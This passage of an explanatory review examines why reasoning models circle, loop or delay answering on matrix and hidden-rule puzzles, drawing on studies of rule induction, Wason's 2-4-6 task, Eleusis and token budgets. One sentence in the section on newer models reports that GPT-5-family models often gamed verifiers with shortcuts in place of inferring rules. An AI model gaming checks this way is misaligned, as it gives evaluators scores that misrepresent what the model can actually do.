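The second row describes circling reasonably well. Confirming again that "add 2" fits the first row of the matrix adds no evidence but gives the model another chance to make a mistake. However, the theory takes the fall in α as given, so it doesn't explain why the model stopped making useful checks, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

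The theory also fits matrix puzzles poorly because it treats a belief as a quantity that changes gradually. On the number puzzle, a model that alternates between "add 2" and the sum is choosing between 5 and 4, and neither rule supports an answer of 4.5. The theory can't account for an unfinished run either, because it assumes the model always has a current belief that it could give as its answer.

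### Where reasoning models did worse

Jin and colleagues tested the idea with hidden rules in four games: chess, Texas hold'em, a dice game and blackjack. Some rules were ordinary, and others were invented for the test. One invented rule let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. A model read a transcript of play and stated the rules it inferred. GPT-4o then judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the real one.

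The paper tests eight models, four of them reasoning models. Most scored above 90% on ordinary rules, but the reasoning models consistently did worse than the others on special rules. For the chess rule just described, the paper reports scores of 55–65% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason at length, and below 25% for the reasoning models.

*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, a later version of the same paper by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, gives exact chess scores and adds two models. The table shows the percentage of rules each model stated correctly.

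| Model | Reasoning model? | Straight line, then two squares | Average of six special rules | Average of six ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 56.7 | 41.3 | 99.0 |
| o1 | yes | 19.3 | 16.9 | 99.2 |
| o3 | yes | 21.3 | 17.1 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 48.0 | 30.6 | 92.6 |
| R1 (January 2025) | yes | 34.0 | 13.7 | 95.6 |
| R1 (May 2025) | yes | 38.0 | 16.8 | 97.1 |

These scores don't quite match the text, since DeepSeek-V3 is below 55% and R1 is above 25%. On that rule, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer R1 differ by only 10 points. But the average gap is large in both families. Each rule appeared in 150 transcripts, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

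GPT-4o judged its own answers, so the judging could have favoured it. Three people checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with all of them, but these only covered rules stated by o3, so the check couldn't have revealed leniency towards GPT-4o's own wording. The comparison between DeepSeek's models doesn't have this problem, and the model without long reasoning still does better.

The games are therefore decent evidence that some reasoning models from 2025 were worse at inferring unusual rules, but much weaker evidence for the theory. Nobody measured α, γ or ε, and because their values can change at every step, the equation could fit almost any pattern of scores.

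The errors that Jin and colleagues found by reading traces also differ from the error ε in the equation, which averages out to zero. They show a systematic bias towards one kind of rule. Between 40% and 61% of failures, depending on the game and model, came from applying arithmetic to things that weren't arithmetical. In one case, the model measured straight-line distances across the chessboard and concluded that a piece could move anywhere within about eight squares. Failures from stopping at the wrong time, which are the most relevant to the predicted rise, never exceeded 8%.

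In another test, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, and its chess scores hardly changed. The instruction told GPT-4o to extract the rule first and explain its reasoning afterwards, so the reasoning may have come too late to affect the rule. The result therefore may not show that the number of steps isn't what hurts.

A better test would follow a single run. Wolf and colleagues cut real traces on mathematics contest problems at successive points and measured how often the model succeeded when continuing from each one. This success rate generally rose over the course of successful traces, but stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful ones. An evaluator could do the same with a matrix puzzle, cutting the trace after each mention of a rule. If extra steps are harmful, the success rate should peak and then fall. If it stays near zero, the model probably never had a usable rule.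 If it stays high in a run that never finished, that would suggest the model had what it needed but didn't stop.

### Whether newer models still show the gap

The newest model in the chess comparison dates from May 2025, and later results are mixed. *MatheMagic* (2025), which asks models to infer altered rules of arithmetic, reports that GPT-5 scored 87.7% with 512 examples. It reports 47.3% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason at length. GPT-5's score shows that a reasoning model can be good at inferring unfamiliar rules, but GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models in the GPT-5 family often took shortcuts instead of inferring a general rule, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 didn't on the same tasks.

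The cleanest comparison would use the same model with reasoning on and off. Haznitrama and colleagues did this with four 2025 models, which did better on multiple-choice matrix puzzles with reasoning off. Nothing here shows whether the gap persists in the strongest models of late 2026, so an evaluator would need to test both settings to find out.

### Easy steps and persistent preferences

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) suggests that overlong reasoning may come from a particular training recipe, from habits in the training data or from the way reasoning models learn in general. Pipis and colleagues attribute much of verbatim looping to imperfect learning, based partly on evidence from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the traces of a larger "teacher". A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop equally often, but on contest mathematics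 a student with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%.

Those rates are for a temperature of zero, at which a model always chooses the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, it chooses more randomly. Every reasoning model in the study looped at low temperatures, and less often at higher ones. The smaller student looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

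To see how imperfect learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find a path through a network of points. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, 70% of moves from the junction follow the correct branch and 30% return to the start. A perfect learner at temperature zero would therefore always take the correct branch.

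Going back is easy to learn because the start is always marked, but choosing the correct branch is hard. A model that can't tell the five branches apart divides the 70% probability of taking a branch equally among them, giving each 14%. Going back still has 30%, so it is the most probable move. At temperature zero, such a model goes to the junction, returns to the start and repeats this without trying a branch. The trained models largely behaved this way and reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. The loops disappeared when the branches were shorter, which made the correct one easier to learn.

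In a matrix puzzle, restating that the first row rises by 2 might be the easy step, and finding an attribute that hasn't appeared in the model's reasoning the hard one. This explanation seems most plausible when the right rule is difficult to find, such as one that treats an absence as a value. It is less convincing for the number puzzle, where the useful step is to look at the second row.

Pipis and colleagues found that small, persistent errors in a model's probabilities are a separate cause of repetition. They made all five branches equally likely in the training examples and had the walker return only from dead ends. There was nothing hard to learn, since a perfect learner would give each branch 20%. But the trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and its favourite branch was the same on consecutive visits to the junction 80% of the time. At temperature zero, these small preferences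 sent it down the same dead ends, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

The model's own earlier choices weren't the only reason for this. Its second-ranked branch was also the same on consecutive visits 60% of the time, even though it never took that branch. On a real mathematics problem about divisibility, a small model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. A model that miscounts the same string each time it returns to a rule may be doing something similar.

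Raising the temperature helps tell these two causes apart. When the model had only slight preferences, sampling more randomly raised its success to about 99% and made its paths as short as a perfect learner's. When the right branch was hard to learn, random sampling reduced the loops but left the paths too long. At a temperature of 1, in a version whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, the average path was 67.4 points long, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. The same check on matrix puzzles would compare both the length of runs and the number of returns at different temperatures.

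They also gave the teacher the text that the small student had written just before it began to loop. The teacher made substantial progress, so the text hadn't made a loop inevitable. An evaluator can repeat this test with a matrix trace if another model accepts it as a starting point. If the second model immediately checks a rule against the second row, the obstacle was probably the first model's choice of next step. If it loops too, the puzzle or the text may be the cause.

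### Loops that reinforce themselves

Duan and colleagues studied what keeps a loop going. They used 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long division, square roots, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi. They distinguished number loops, in which the model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Number loops occurred in every type of model. Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning training, at under 3%, but reached 45% in one small reasoning model.

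They trace number loops to tasks that need long strings of digits, where the digits may repeat naturally. Matrix puzzles rarely need such strings, so statement loops are more relevant. Statement loops tended to begin when a model could neither solve the problem nor give up. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became frequent, and the model attended unusually strongly to their earlier occurrences.

Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In these models, most of it went to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, which makes a V shape on a graph. This normally works well, but once the recent text consists of repetitions, the model attends mainly to those, which makes another repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar effect in their network task. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, a model that had begun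 to loop became steadily more likely to continue.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict statement loops from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score x for how much the state resembles one inside a loop. A running total S then accumulates the scores:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in normal runs. If r is 0.2 and three sentences score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the total is 0, then 0.4, then 0.9. The total soon falls back after an occasional high score, but a series of high scores raises it enough to trigger an alarm.

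Across eight models, the alarm caught 64–76% of loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also went off in 24–34% of normal runs. If 10% of runs loop, and the alarm flags 76% of those and 28% of normal runs, less than a quarter of the runs it flags will be loops. That makes it more useful for choosing traces to read than for stopping runs automatically. It also needs access to internal states, so an outside evaluator can use it only on open models.

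Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and size, but in their results statement loops fell as Qwen3 models grew, from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% across three sizes. Number loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%, so the combined rate doesn't show this drop. The studies disagree more clearly about distillation. One of the most stable small models in Duan and colleagues' study was distilled, so distillation doesn't always produce a model that loops.

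### From verbatim loops to circling

Only part of this research applies when a model keeps returning to the same rule in different words. The explanation based on attention depends on the recent text being nearly identical. A model that describes "add 2" differently each time has less repeated text to reinforce, so this mechanism should be weaker, though similar wording could still have some effect.

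The preference for easy steps carries over better in principle, because a model can take the same unhelpful step in many different words. But the network task can't confirm this, since each point is a single token and a model can't return to a point without repeating its token.

In some real traces, models do repeat ideas in new wording. As described earlier, Pipis and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both found traces in which the ideas repeated before the text did. In a logic-grid trace, Li and colleagues found a model working out a result a second time without reusing any of the word sequences that a repetition detector looks for.

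Verbatim loops are also too rare in strong commercial models to explain many unfinished runs. Even on problems chosen to cause them, Duan and colleagues found statement loops in only 0.3% of responses from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on. If a comparable model often runs out of tokens on matrix puzzles, the evaluator should first look at how the model searches for rules, which rules it rejects and how it decides to stop.

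When an open model keeps circling through the same rules, the evaluator can test whether the wording of its trace contributes. The evaluator makes three copies of the trace, keeping the repeated passages in the first, removing them from the second, and rephrasing them in the third. The model then continues from each copy several times. If only the first copy leads to more circling, the repeated wording was sustaining it. If the first and third both do, the repeated ideas matter more than their wording. If all three do, the cause probably lies in the puzzle or in how the model chooses its next step.

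## Testing whether a model checks its rules and knows when to answer

In a matrix puzzle, the solver sees all the evidence at once and gives one answer. The number puzzle, for example, already includes the row that distinguishes the "add 2" rule from the sum rule, so the solver never has to work out what evidence would decide between them. The score also doesn't measure how promptly a model answers once it has the rule.

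Interactive hidden-rule tasks can measure both whether a model checks its rules and whether it knows when to answer. The model starts with one example, such as 2 4 6, proposes others, and learns whether each one fits the hidden rule. To distinguish "add 2 each time" from "the third number is the sum of the first two", it has to come up with a test such as 3 5 7, which fits only the first rule. If it can also announce a rule at any point, the evaluator can see how long it waits after finding the right one. The games of Jin and colleagues in the previous section measure neither ability, because the models read finished transcripts of play.

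### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Most of these tasks derive from an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned whether each set fitted. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, they carried on, for up to 45 minutes in total.

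The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The example suggests a narrower rule, such as "add 2", and every set that fits the narrower rule also fits the real one. A student who tests only sets like 8 10 12 and 20 22 24 gets a yes every time and never discovers the mistake.

Six of the 29 students were right on their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. In the end, 21 found the rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tested more sets before announcing, an average of eight compared with fewer than four for the 22.

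A set that breaks the student's rule refutes it only if the answer is yes. The set 6 4 2 gets a no, as "add 2" predicts, so the student learns nothing about that rule. The set 1 17 23 also breaks "add 2" but gets a yes, so "add 2" must be wrong.

Three students came close to circling when they announced a rule, learned that it was wrong, and later announced the same rule in different words. One said first that the middle number was the mean of the other two, and later that adding the difference between the first two to the second gave the third. Both describe equal steps between the numbers. Wason suggests that these students thought they had changed the rule because they had changed its wording. This is a good reason to code rules by what they predict, as recommended earlier for reasoning traces.

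### When a test that fits the rule can refute it

Psychologists often use the term confirmation bias for a preference for tests that fit one's own rule. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that such tests can also refute a rule, depending on how it relates to the hidden one. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations between the two rules. The table illustrates three of them with number rules that all fit the sequence 2 4 6.

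| Solver's rule | Hidden rule | Relation | A test that refutes the solver's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 each time | Increasing order | Solver's rule is too narrow | 1 5 9 breaks the solver's rule but gets a yes |
| Increasing order | Add 2 each time | Solver's rule is too broad | 1 5 9 fits the solver's rule but gets a no |
| All even | Increasing order | The rules partly overlap | 6 4 2 fits the solver's rule but gets a no, and 1 2 3 breaks it but gets a yes |

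Wason's task is an example of the first case, the only one in which testing sets that fit the guessed rule can never expose the mistake. The objection is therefore right in general, but it doesn't excuse the students who tested only such sets.

When a solver tries "add 2" on the second row of the number puzzle, they expect the rule to fit, but the test can still fail. A model that rarely tries examples that would break its own rule in Wason's task may therefore still be good at checking rules in a matrix.

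### Number rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's task for language models. It used 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd" and "descending", in four groups of four. Each starting set of numbers fitted all four rules in its group, so the model couldn't identify the hidden rule from that set alone. In each of the 80 games, the model spent 45 rounds alternating between stating its current guess at the rule and proposing three numbers to test.

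To classify a test, a language model turned the stated rule into a short program that checked whether the proposed numbers obeyed the rule. The researchers report the ratio of tests that broke the model's rule to tests that fitted it. The table shows this ratio converted to a percentage of all tests. Three Qwen3 models appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on.

| Model | Reasoning | Hidden rules found (%) | Tests that broke the model's own rule (%) |
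|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23 | 42 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 21 | 27 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | yes | 35 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 50 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 73 | 40 |

Every model mostly proposed numbers that fitted its own rule. Within both the reasoning and non-reasoning groups, models that more often proposed numbers that did not fit their rules also found more of the hidden rules. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias makes models discover rules more slowly and less often.

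The Qwen3 models complicate this. With reasoning on, each found more rules even though a smaller share of its tests went against its current rule. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better candidate rules. For the two smaller Qwen3 models with reasoning on, the share of tests against the current rule was also slightly lower in solved games than in unsolved ones.

GPT-4o's results show why an evaluator should also record when a model finds the rule. All of its successes came from its first guess, before it had tested anything, and in up to 45 rounds of testing it never moved from a wrong rule to the right one.

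A further experiment suggests that coming up with the right rule was a large part of the difficulty. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of equally likely rules and allowed only four tests and five guesses. The models found between 69% and 79% of the rules. Five different guesses from a list of twelve would include the right one by luck 42% of the time, so the models got some use from their tests. But most of the improvement over the earlier scores could come from having the list.

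The same researchers also tried the Blicket test, in which the solver places objects on a machine to learn which ones switch it on and how they combine. Reasoning didn't consistently help. Llama-3.3-70B solved 78% of the games without reasoning, while its version distilled from R1 solved 41%.

Neither task measures whether a model commits to a rule. The model has to state a rule in every round, gets no feedback on it, and receives credit if any rule it stated was right, even if it later dropped that rule. A model that cycled through four rules for 45 rounds would get full marks as long as one of them was correct.

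### Word categories

Bertolazzi and colleagues let the model choose when to guess. In their version, the model sees three words, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to find a hidden category that includes them all. The examples come from a narrower category (here, vertebrates) than the hidden one (animals), so the obvious first idea is usually too narrow, as in Wason's task. On each of up to 20 turns, the model either tests three more words or guesses the category. A right guess ends the game, and a wrong one uses up a turn. A second copy of the same model acts as referee.

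Twelve models played 100 games each. Among the models without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, solving 41% of its games, and the others solved 33–35%. The best reasoning models were GPT-5.2-Chat, which solved 75%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 68%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 12% and 21%.

The referee also used the model's stated rule and its reasons for choosing the words in each test to judge whether the model expected them to fit. GPT-5.2-Chat expected its words to fit in 27% of tests, compared with 66–82% for models without reasoning. Across the twelve models, those that more often expected their words to fit tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78).

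This is stronger evidence than the number game, because the researchers also checked whether the models chose the right tests. GPT-5 Mini compared the model's current rule with the hidden category on every turn. For nearly all models, the current rule was too narrow on more than half of turns, and on those turns only a test outside the rule could have refuted it. About half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests refuted its current rule, compared with 18% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The referee's mistakes had no clear effect on success.

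Llama 4 Maverick was also the quickest to guess, averaging almost seven guesses per game, and it seems to have used them in place of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.89 guesses per game, which Bertolazzi and colleagues take as a sign that it didn't commit too early. But an average below one means that it made no guess in at least 11 of its 100 games, so it can't have succeeded in those. They also found that some stronger models reached the right category, then abandoned it or ran out of turns without guessing. This is the closest equivalent in these games to a matrix run in which the model finds the rule but never answers.

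### Eleusis and the price of waiting

Eleusis, a card game that Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s, makes it possible to quantify the penalty for waiting to answer. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) adapts it into a single-player test. The model holds twelve cards from two ordinary decks and plays one per turn. A program accepts or rejects the card according to a hidden rule, such as "colours must alternate". There are 26 rules, and each model plays each rule with three different shuffles, for a total of 78 rounds. A round lasts at most 30 turns.

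On every turn the model also states its best current rule, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to make a formal guess. The test is useful here because the stated rule shows whether the model had the right rule before it decided to guess.

A program compares the stated rule with the hidden one by simulating 100 continuations of the game and checking that both rules accept the same cards. For example, if the hidden rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, "only red cards" counts as correct because both rules accept only red cards from then on.

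The score for a solved round is

(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

so a right guess on turn 10 after one wrong guess earns 19 points. Each turn of delay costs 1 point and each wrong guess costs 2. If p is the probability that the current rule is right, guessing now instead of waiting a turn saves 1 point with probability p and loses 2 points with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

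which is positive when p > 2/3. At a probability of 0.8, guessing gains 0.4 points on average, and at 0.6 it loses 0.2. More generally, if a wrong guess costs w and a turn of delay costs d, the threshold is w/(w + d). The calculation assumes that one more turn would settle whether the rule is right. If it wouldn't, waiting is less useful and the threshold is lower.

The threshold also limits how often a well-calibrated model should be wrong. A model that always guessed at exactly 2/3 confidence would average half a wrong guess for every right one, and a model that waited for higher confidence would average fewer. Most of the models in Louapre's study made more than half a wrong guess per round, and they typically waited about one turn or less before guessing once they had the right rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and R1 were especially quick to guess.

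The models were also overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, the stated rule was often right only about 20% of the time, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average. Most models waited to guess until they reported a confidence of at least 8, which partly offset their overconfidence.

The 20% figure counts turns, though, which makes it look worse than a count of rules would. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in one rule in each of ten rounds. In five rounds the rule is right, and the model guesses it immediately. In the other five it is wrong, and the model keeps it for four turns. Half of the rules are right, but they account for only 5 of the 25 turns, or 20%.

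OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models behaved very differently from the rest. The table compares them with DeepSeek V3.2 on an updated version of the benchmark that covers 15 models and settings.

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Turns with the right rule before guessing | Points lost to wrong guesses | Points lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
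| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but finished only fifth because it waited so long to answer. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 tied at 15.1 points, even though one lost most of its points to delay and the other lost slightly more to wrong guesses.

Some of GPT-5.2 Pro's delay may have been sensible. The 4.6 turns are counted from when its stated rule was right, which it couldn't know at the time. If it was only 50% confident, it was below the 2/3 threshold for guessing and should have waited. But GPT-5.2 Pro was well calibrated, and slightly underconfident at levels 8 and 9, so it would probably have scored more by guessing sooner. An evaluator can separate sensible delay from excessive delay by counting only the turns on which the model's confidence was above the threshold.

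Models therefore sometimes fail to commit to a rule and sometimes commit too hastily, and which error is more common depends on the model. GPT-5.2 Pro delayed its guesses, but it may not have been going over the same ideas repeatedly, since it collected new evidence by playing a card on each turn and nearly always guessed in the end.

### Stating a rule without testing it

A study of more recent games shows hasty commitment in greater detail. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one group of 50 plays that ended partway through a level, the model had stated a rule every time. It tested the rule properly before relying on it in 11 plays, partly in 25, and not at all in 14.

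Those counts are unreliable. AI agents classified the plays, and a second reading of 32 of them, done without access to the first labels, found a test in 21 plays, while the first reading had found a test in only 8 of the same 32. Counting tests reliably requires a stricter definition. In the number game, a program can apply one by checking whether two rules that are still possible predict different answers.

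One of their examples shows what such a definition has to exclude. The model touched a white plus sign, which rotated a key to match the goal. It saw the key change but assumed that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened. Both explanations predicted this, so the result couldn't show which was right. A human player in the same position stepped on the plus again and saw the key turn a second time.

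*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a similar case with a stronger model. An agent running Claude Opus 5 failed once to fuse two gems, concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", and treated its list of recipes as complete. It then repeated the same plan. This is one example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5 does this.

A model can check its rules more often and still perform worse. Aioanei and colleagues trained their model on examples that all contained a check. Afterwards it compared 82% of its stated rules with the game record, up from 18%, but on 30 new games it completed 55 levels instead of 141. Its replies had become more than three times as long under the same time limit, and other behaviour had changed too, so the checks may not have caused the whole decline. Because every example contained a check, the training could not have taught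 the model when a check is worth the time.

### Running a game beside the matrices

The most useful game for a matrix evaluator would use the same rules as the matrices. The model might see the row 2 4 6, propose other rows, and learn whether they obey a hidden rule such as "add 2", the sum or increasing order. The evaluator can run it as follows:

1. Choose starting rows that fit several rules, and vary the hidden rule so that the obvious first idea is sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad.
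2. On each turn, ask for the current rule, a confidence level, a row to test, and a decision on whether to answer.
3. Tell the model what a wrong answer and a turn of delay cost.
4. Use a program to compare the stated rule with the hidden one on many rows.
5. Record the tests that could separate live rules, the wrong answers, the turns of delay above the confidence threshold, and the games with no answer.

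The first measure in step 5 is better than counting tests that break the model's own rule. If the model favours "add 2" but is still considering the sum, 3 5 7 is the right row to propose, but Jhaveri and colleagues' method would count it as confirmatory because it fits "add 2".

The hidden rules should include some that the model can usually find, because we can't test whether a model commits to the right rule if it never finds it. In the first version of the Eleusis benchmark, success rates ranged from 100% for "only red cards" to 8% for a rule about ranks appearing in distinct pairs.

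Telling the model the rule and testing whether it can apply it makes the results easier to interpret. In *Witness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 on eight puzzle games when given the rules in writing, 34.1 points higher than with a prompt of the same length that gave only general advice. This suggests that its main difficulty was finding the rules. Another model still had substantial difficulty after receiving the rules, so finding them can't have been its only problem.

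The other control is a player that doesn't reason. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that simple strategies could get through all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and that repeating a single action would have beaten the paper's own agent on 18 of them. For a number game, the equivalent would be a program that proposes random rows and guesses the most common rule.

### What changes in a one-shot matrix

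In Eleusis, a player loses points for a wrong guess and for every turn of delay, whereas a matrix test usually gives zero for either a wrong answer or no answer. With w = 0, the threshold w/(w + d) is also zero, so any answer is at least as good as none. A model loses no points by waiting unless it reaches the output limit before it answers, in which case it scores zero on that item. A model as cautious as GPT-5.2 Pro could therefore do very well on matrices with plenty of tokens and badly with few.

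Eleusis also gives the model feedback that a matrix does not. The model learns when a guess is wrong and it needs to try another rule, and each new card may expose a mistake. In a matrix, the model has to find the conflict itself in cells it has already seen. Wason made the related point that when a task displays every example from the start, the solver knows that all the available evidence is present. Continuing to look for more evidence may be right in a game, but in a matrix the model can only reread the same cells.

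In the games, the model also works in turns and is repeatedly asked for a rule. This could interrupt circling that would continue in a single long trace, so a model that commits to a rule promptly in a game might still circle on a matrix problem. A delay of 4.6 turns also can't be converted into a number of tokens.

None of these studies also gave its models matrix puzzles, so it isn't known whether caution in a game predicts unfinished runs on matrices. An evaluator could test this by giving the same models both tasks and comparing each model's delay in the game with its share of unfinished matrix runs.

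## Setting and reporting the token budget

An unfinished run usually scores zero, so a model's score on the matrices depends partly on the token limit the evaluator sets and how they handle runs that reach it.

### Four things called a budget

| Control | What happens when the reasoning gets long | What a zero can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Budget stated in the prompt | Nothing, unless the model complies | A wrong answer, or a run that hit some other limit |
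| Effort setting, such as "medium" or "high" | The model tends to reason for less or more time, with no fixed number of tokens | The same |
| Hard output limit | The text stops | A wrong answer or an unfinished run |
| Forced answer at the limit | A program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer | A wrong answer, perhaps based on half-finished reasoning |

Studies often combine these controls. Haznitrama and colleagues stated a budget in their prompts of 30,000 tokens for models with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, and 60,000 tokens for models with a window about twice that size or larger. The only hard limit was each model's maximum output. A smaller-window model that used its whole stated budget would have had only about 2,000 tokens left for the puzzle and the answer. The prompt also asked for an explanation before the answer, so a model that had already reasoned at length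 may have worked through the puzzle a second time.

Reasoning effort also differed, with GPT-5 and o4-mini run at medium and Gemini 3 Pro at high, so the scores given earlier don't compare the three models on equal terms.

A hard token limit can change a score drastically. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of several limits on a task with long answers. Limits of 8, 16 and 64 tokens cut off every response. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of responses and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512, it cut off 3.0% and accuracy was 92.04%.

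At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% counted as correct, so at least a tenth of all responses were both cut off and correct. Presumably the scoring program found the right answer in the unfinished text. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether a response hit the limit and whether it contains a readable answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a common mistake in which evaluators copy a token limit from tests of models that don't reason at length. The reasoning model reaches the limit before answering, so its measured accuracy mostly reflects the limit.

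A single limit can mislead even when it looks generous. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, measured open models on tasks such as school arithmetic and found that accuracy is near zero when the limit is shorter than a typical solution, rises steeply around that length, and then levels off. They fit this curve with the formula

accuracy = p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

where g is the limit, p is the accuracy with unlimited tokens, g₀ is roughly the median length of a solution, and κ sets how steep the rise is. For an imaginary model with p = 80%, g₀ = 6,000 and κ = 3, the results are:

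| Limit in tokens | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 8.9 | 40.0 | 71.1 | 78.8 |

An evaluator who tested only at 3,000 tokens would conclude that the model can't do the puzzles. Testing at 12,000 and 24,000 tokens shows that the curve is levelling off. We can't tell from the formula why it levels off where it does, because runs that would never settle on a rule lower p in the same way as runs that end in a wrong answer.

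### Switching reasoning off

Haznitrama and colleagues don't give scores with reasoning on for Claude Sonnet 4 or Grok 4 Fast, the two models that had exhausted their output limits. They report scores with reasoning on and off for four other models. The table shows the percentage of matrix puzzles each model answered correctly.

| Model | Text with options: on | Text with options: off | Free text answer: on | Free text answer: off | Pictures: on | Pictures: off |
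|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 69.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0 | 63.5 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 1.4 |

On multiple-choice text puzzles, the gains were about 17, 19, 32 and 43 points. The effects on free-response and picture puzzles were mixed and not statistically significant.

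In the earlier table, Grok 4 Fast had the highest score on text puzzles with options, 69.0%, but it had reasoning off while most of the other models had it on. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast matched that score.

Haznitrama and colleagues say that wrong options derail long reasoning, but unfinished runs could produce the same gains even if the options had no such effect. If 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs didn't finish and it was 69% accurate on the rest, it would score about 52%, which is what it scored. For GLM 4.6V, about half of the runs would have to be unfinished to explain the gain.

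Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points lower on the free answers with its reasoning off, but this doesn't settle the question, because reasoning could easily help a model build a string even if some runs hit the token limit before finishing. A count of unfinished runs would distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't give one.

With reasoning off, the researchers also changed the prompt to instruct the models to give only the final answer, which may have made the answers easier for a program to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off, so the researchers instructed it not to reason, but it may still have done some hidden reasoning.

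### What a score below chance implies

GLM 4.5V's 3.5% on text puzzles with options probably reflects missing answers, since guessing would give 12.5%. The score also gives a rough limit on how many puzzles the model answered. If it did at least as well as guessing on those, it answered at most 3.5/12.5, or 28%, of all the puzzles, so at least 144 of the 200 runs ended without a readable answer.

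This bound is rough, because an unlucky guesser could get only 7 right out of about 100, which would raise the bound to roughly half of the runs. If the model was instead as accurate on the puzzles it answered as it was with reasoning off (46%), it answered only about 15.

The calculation would fail if the model were biased towards wrong options, because its accuracy on answered puzzles could then fall below 12.5%. But the same model got 46.0% with reasoning off, so it could often pick the right option. Running out of tokens is also a known problem with GLM 5.1, a later model from the same developer, Z.ai. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about national history, found that GLM 5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases under a fixed output limit, compared with about 95% with reasoning off.

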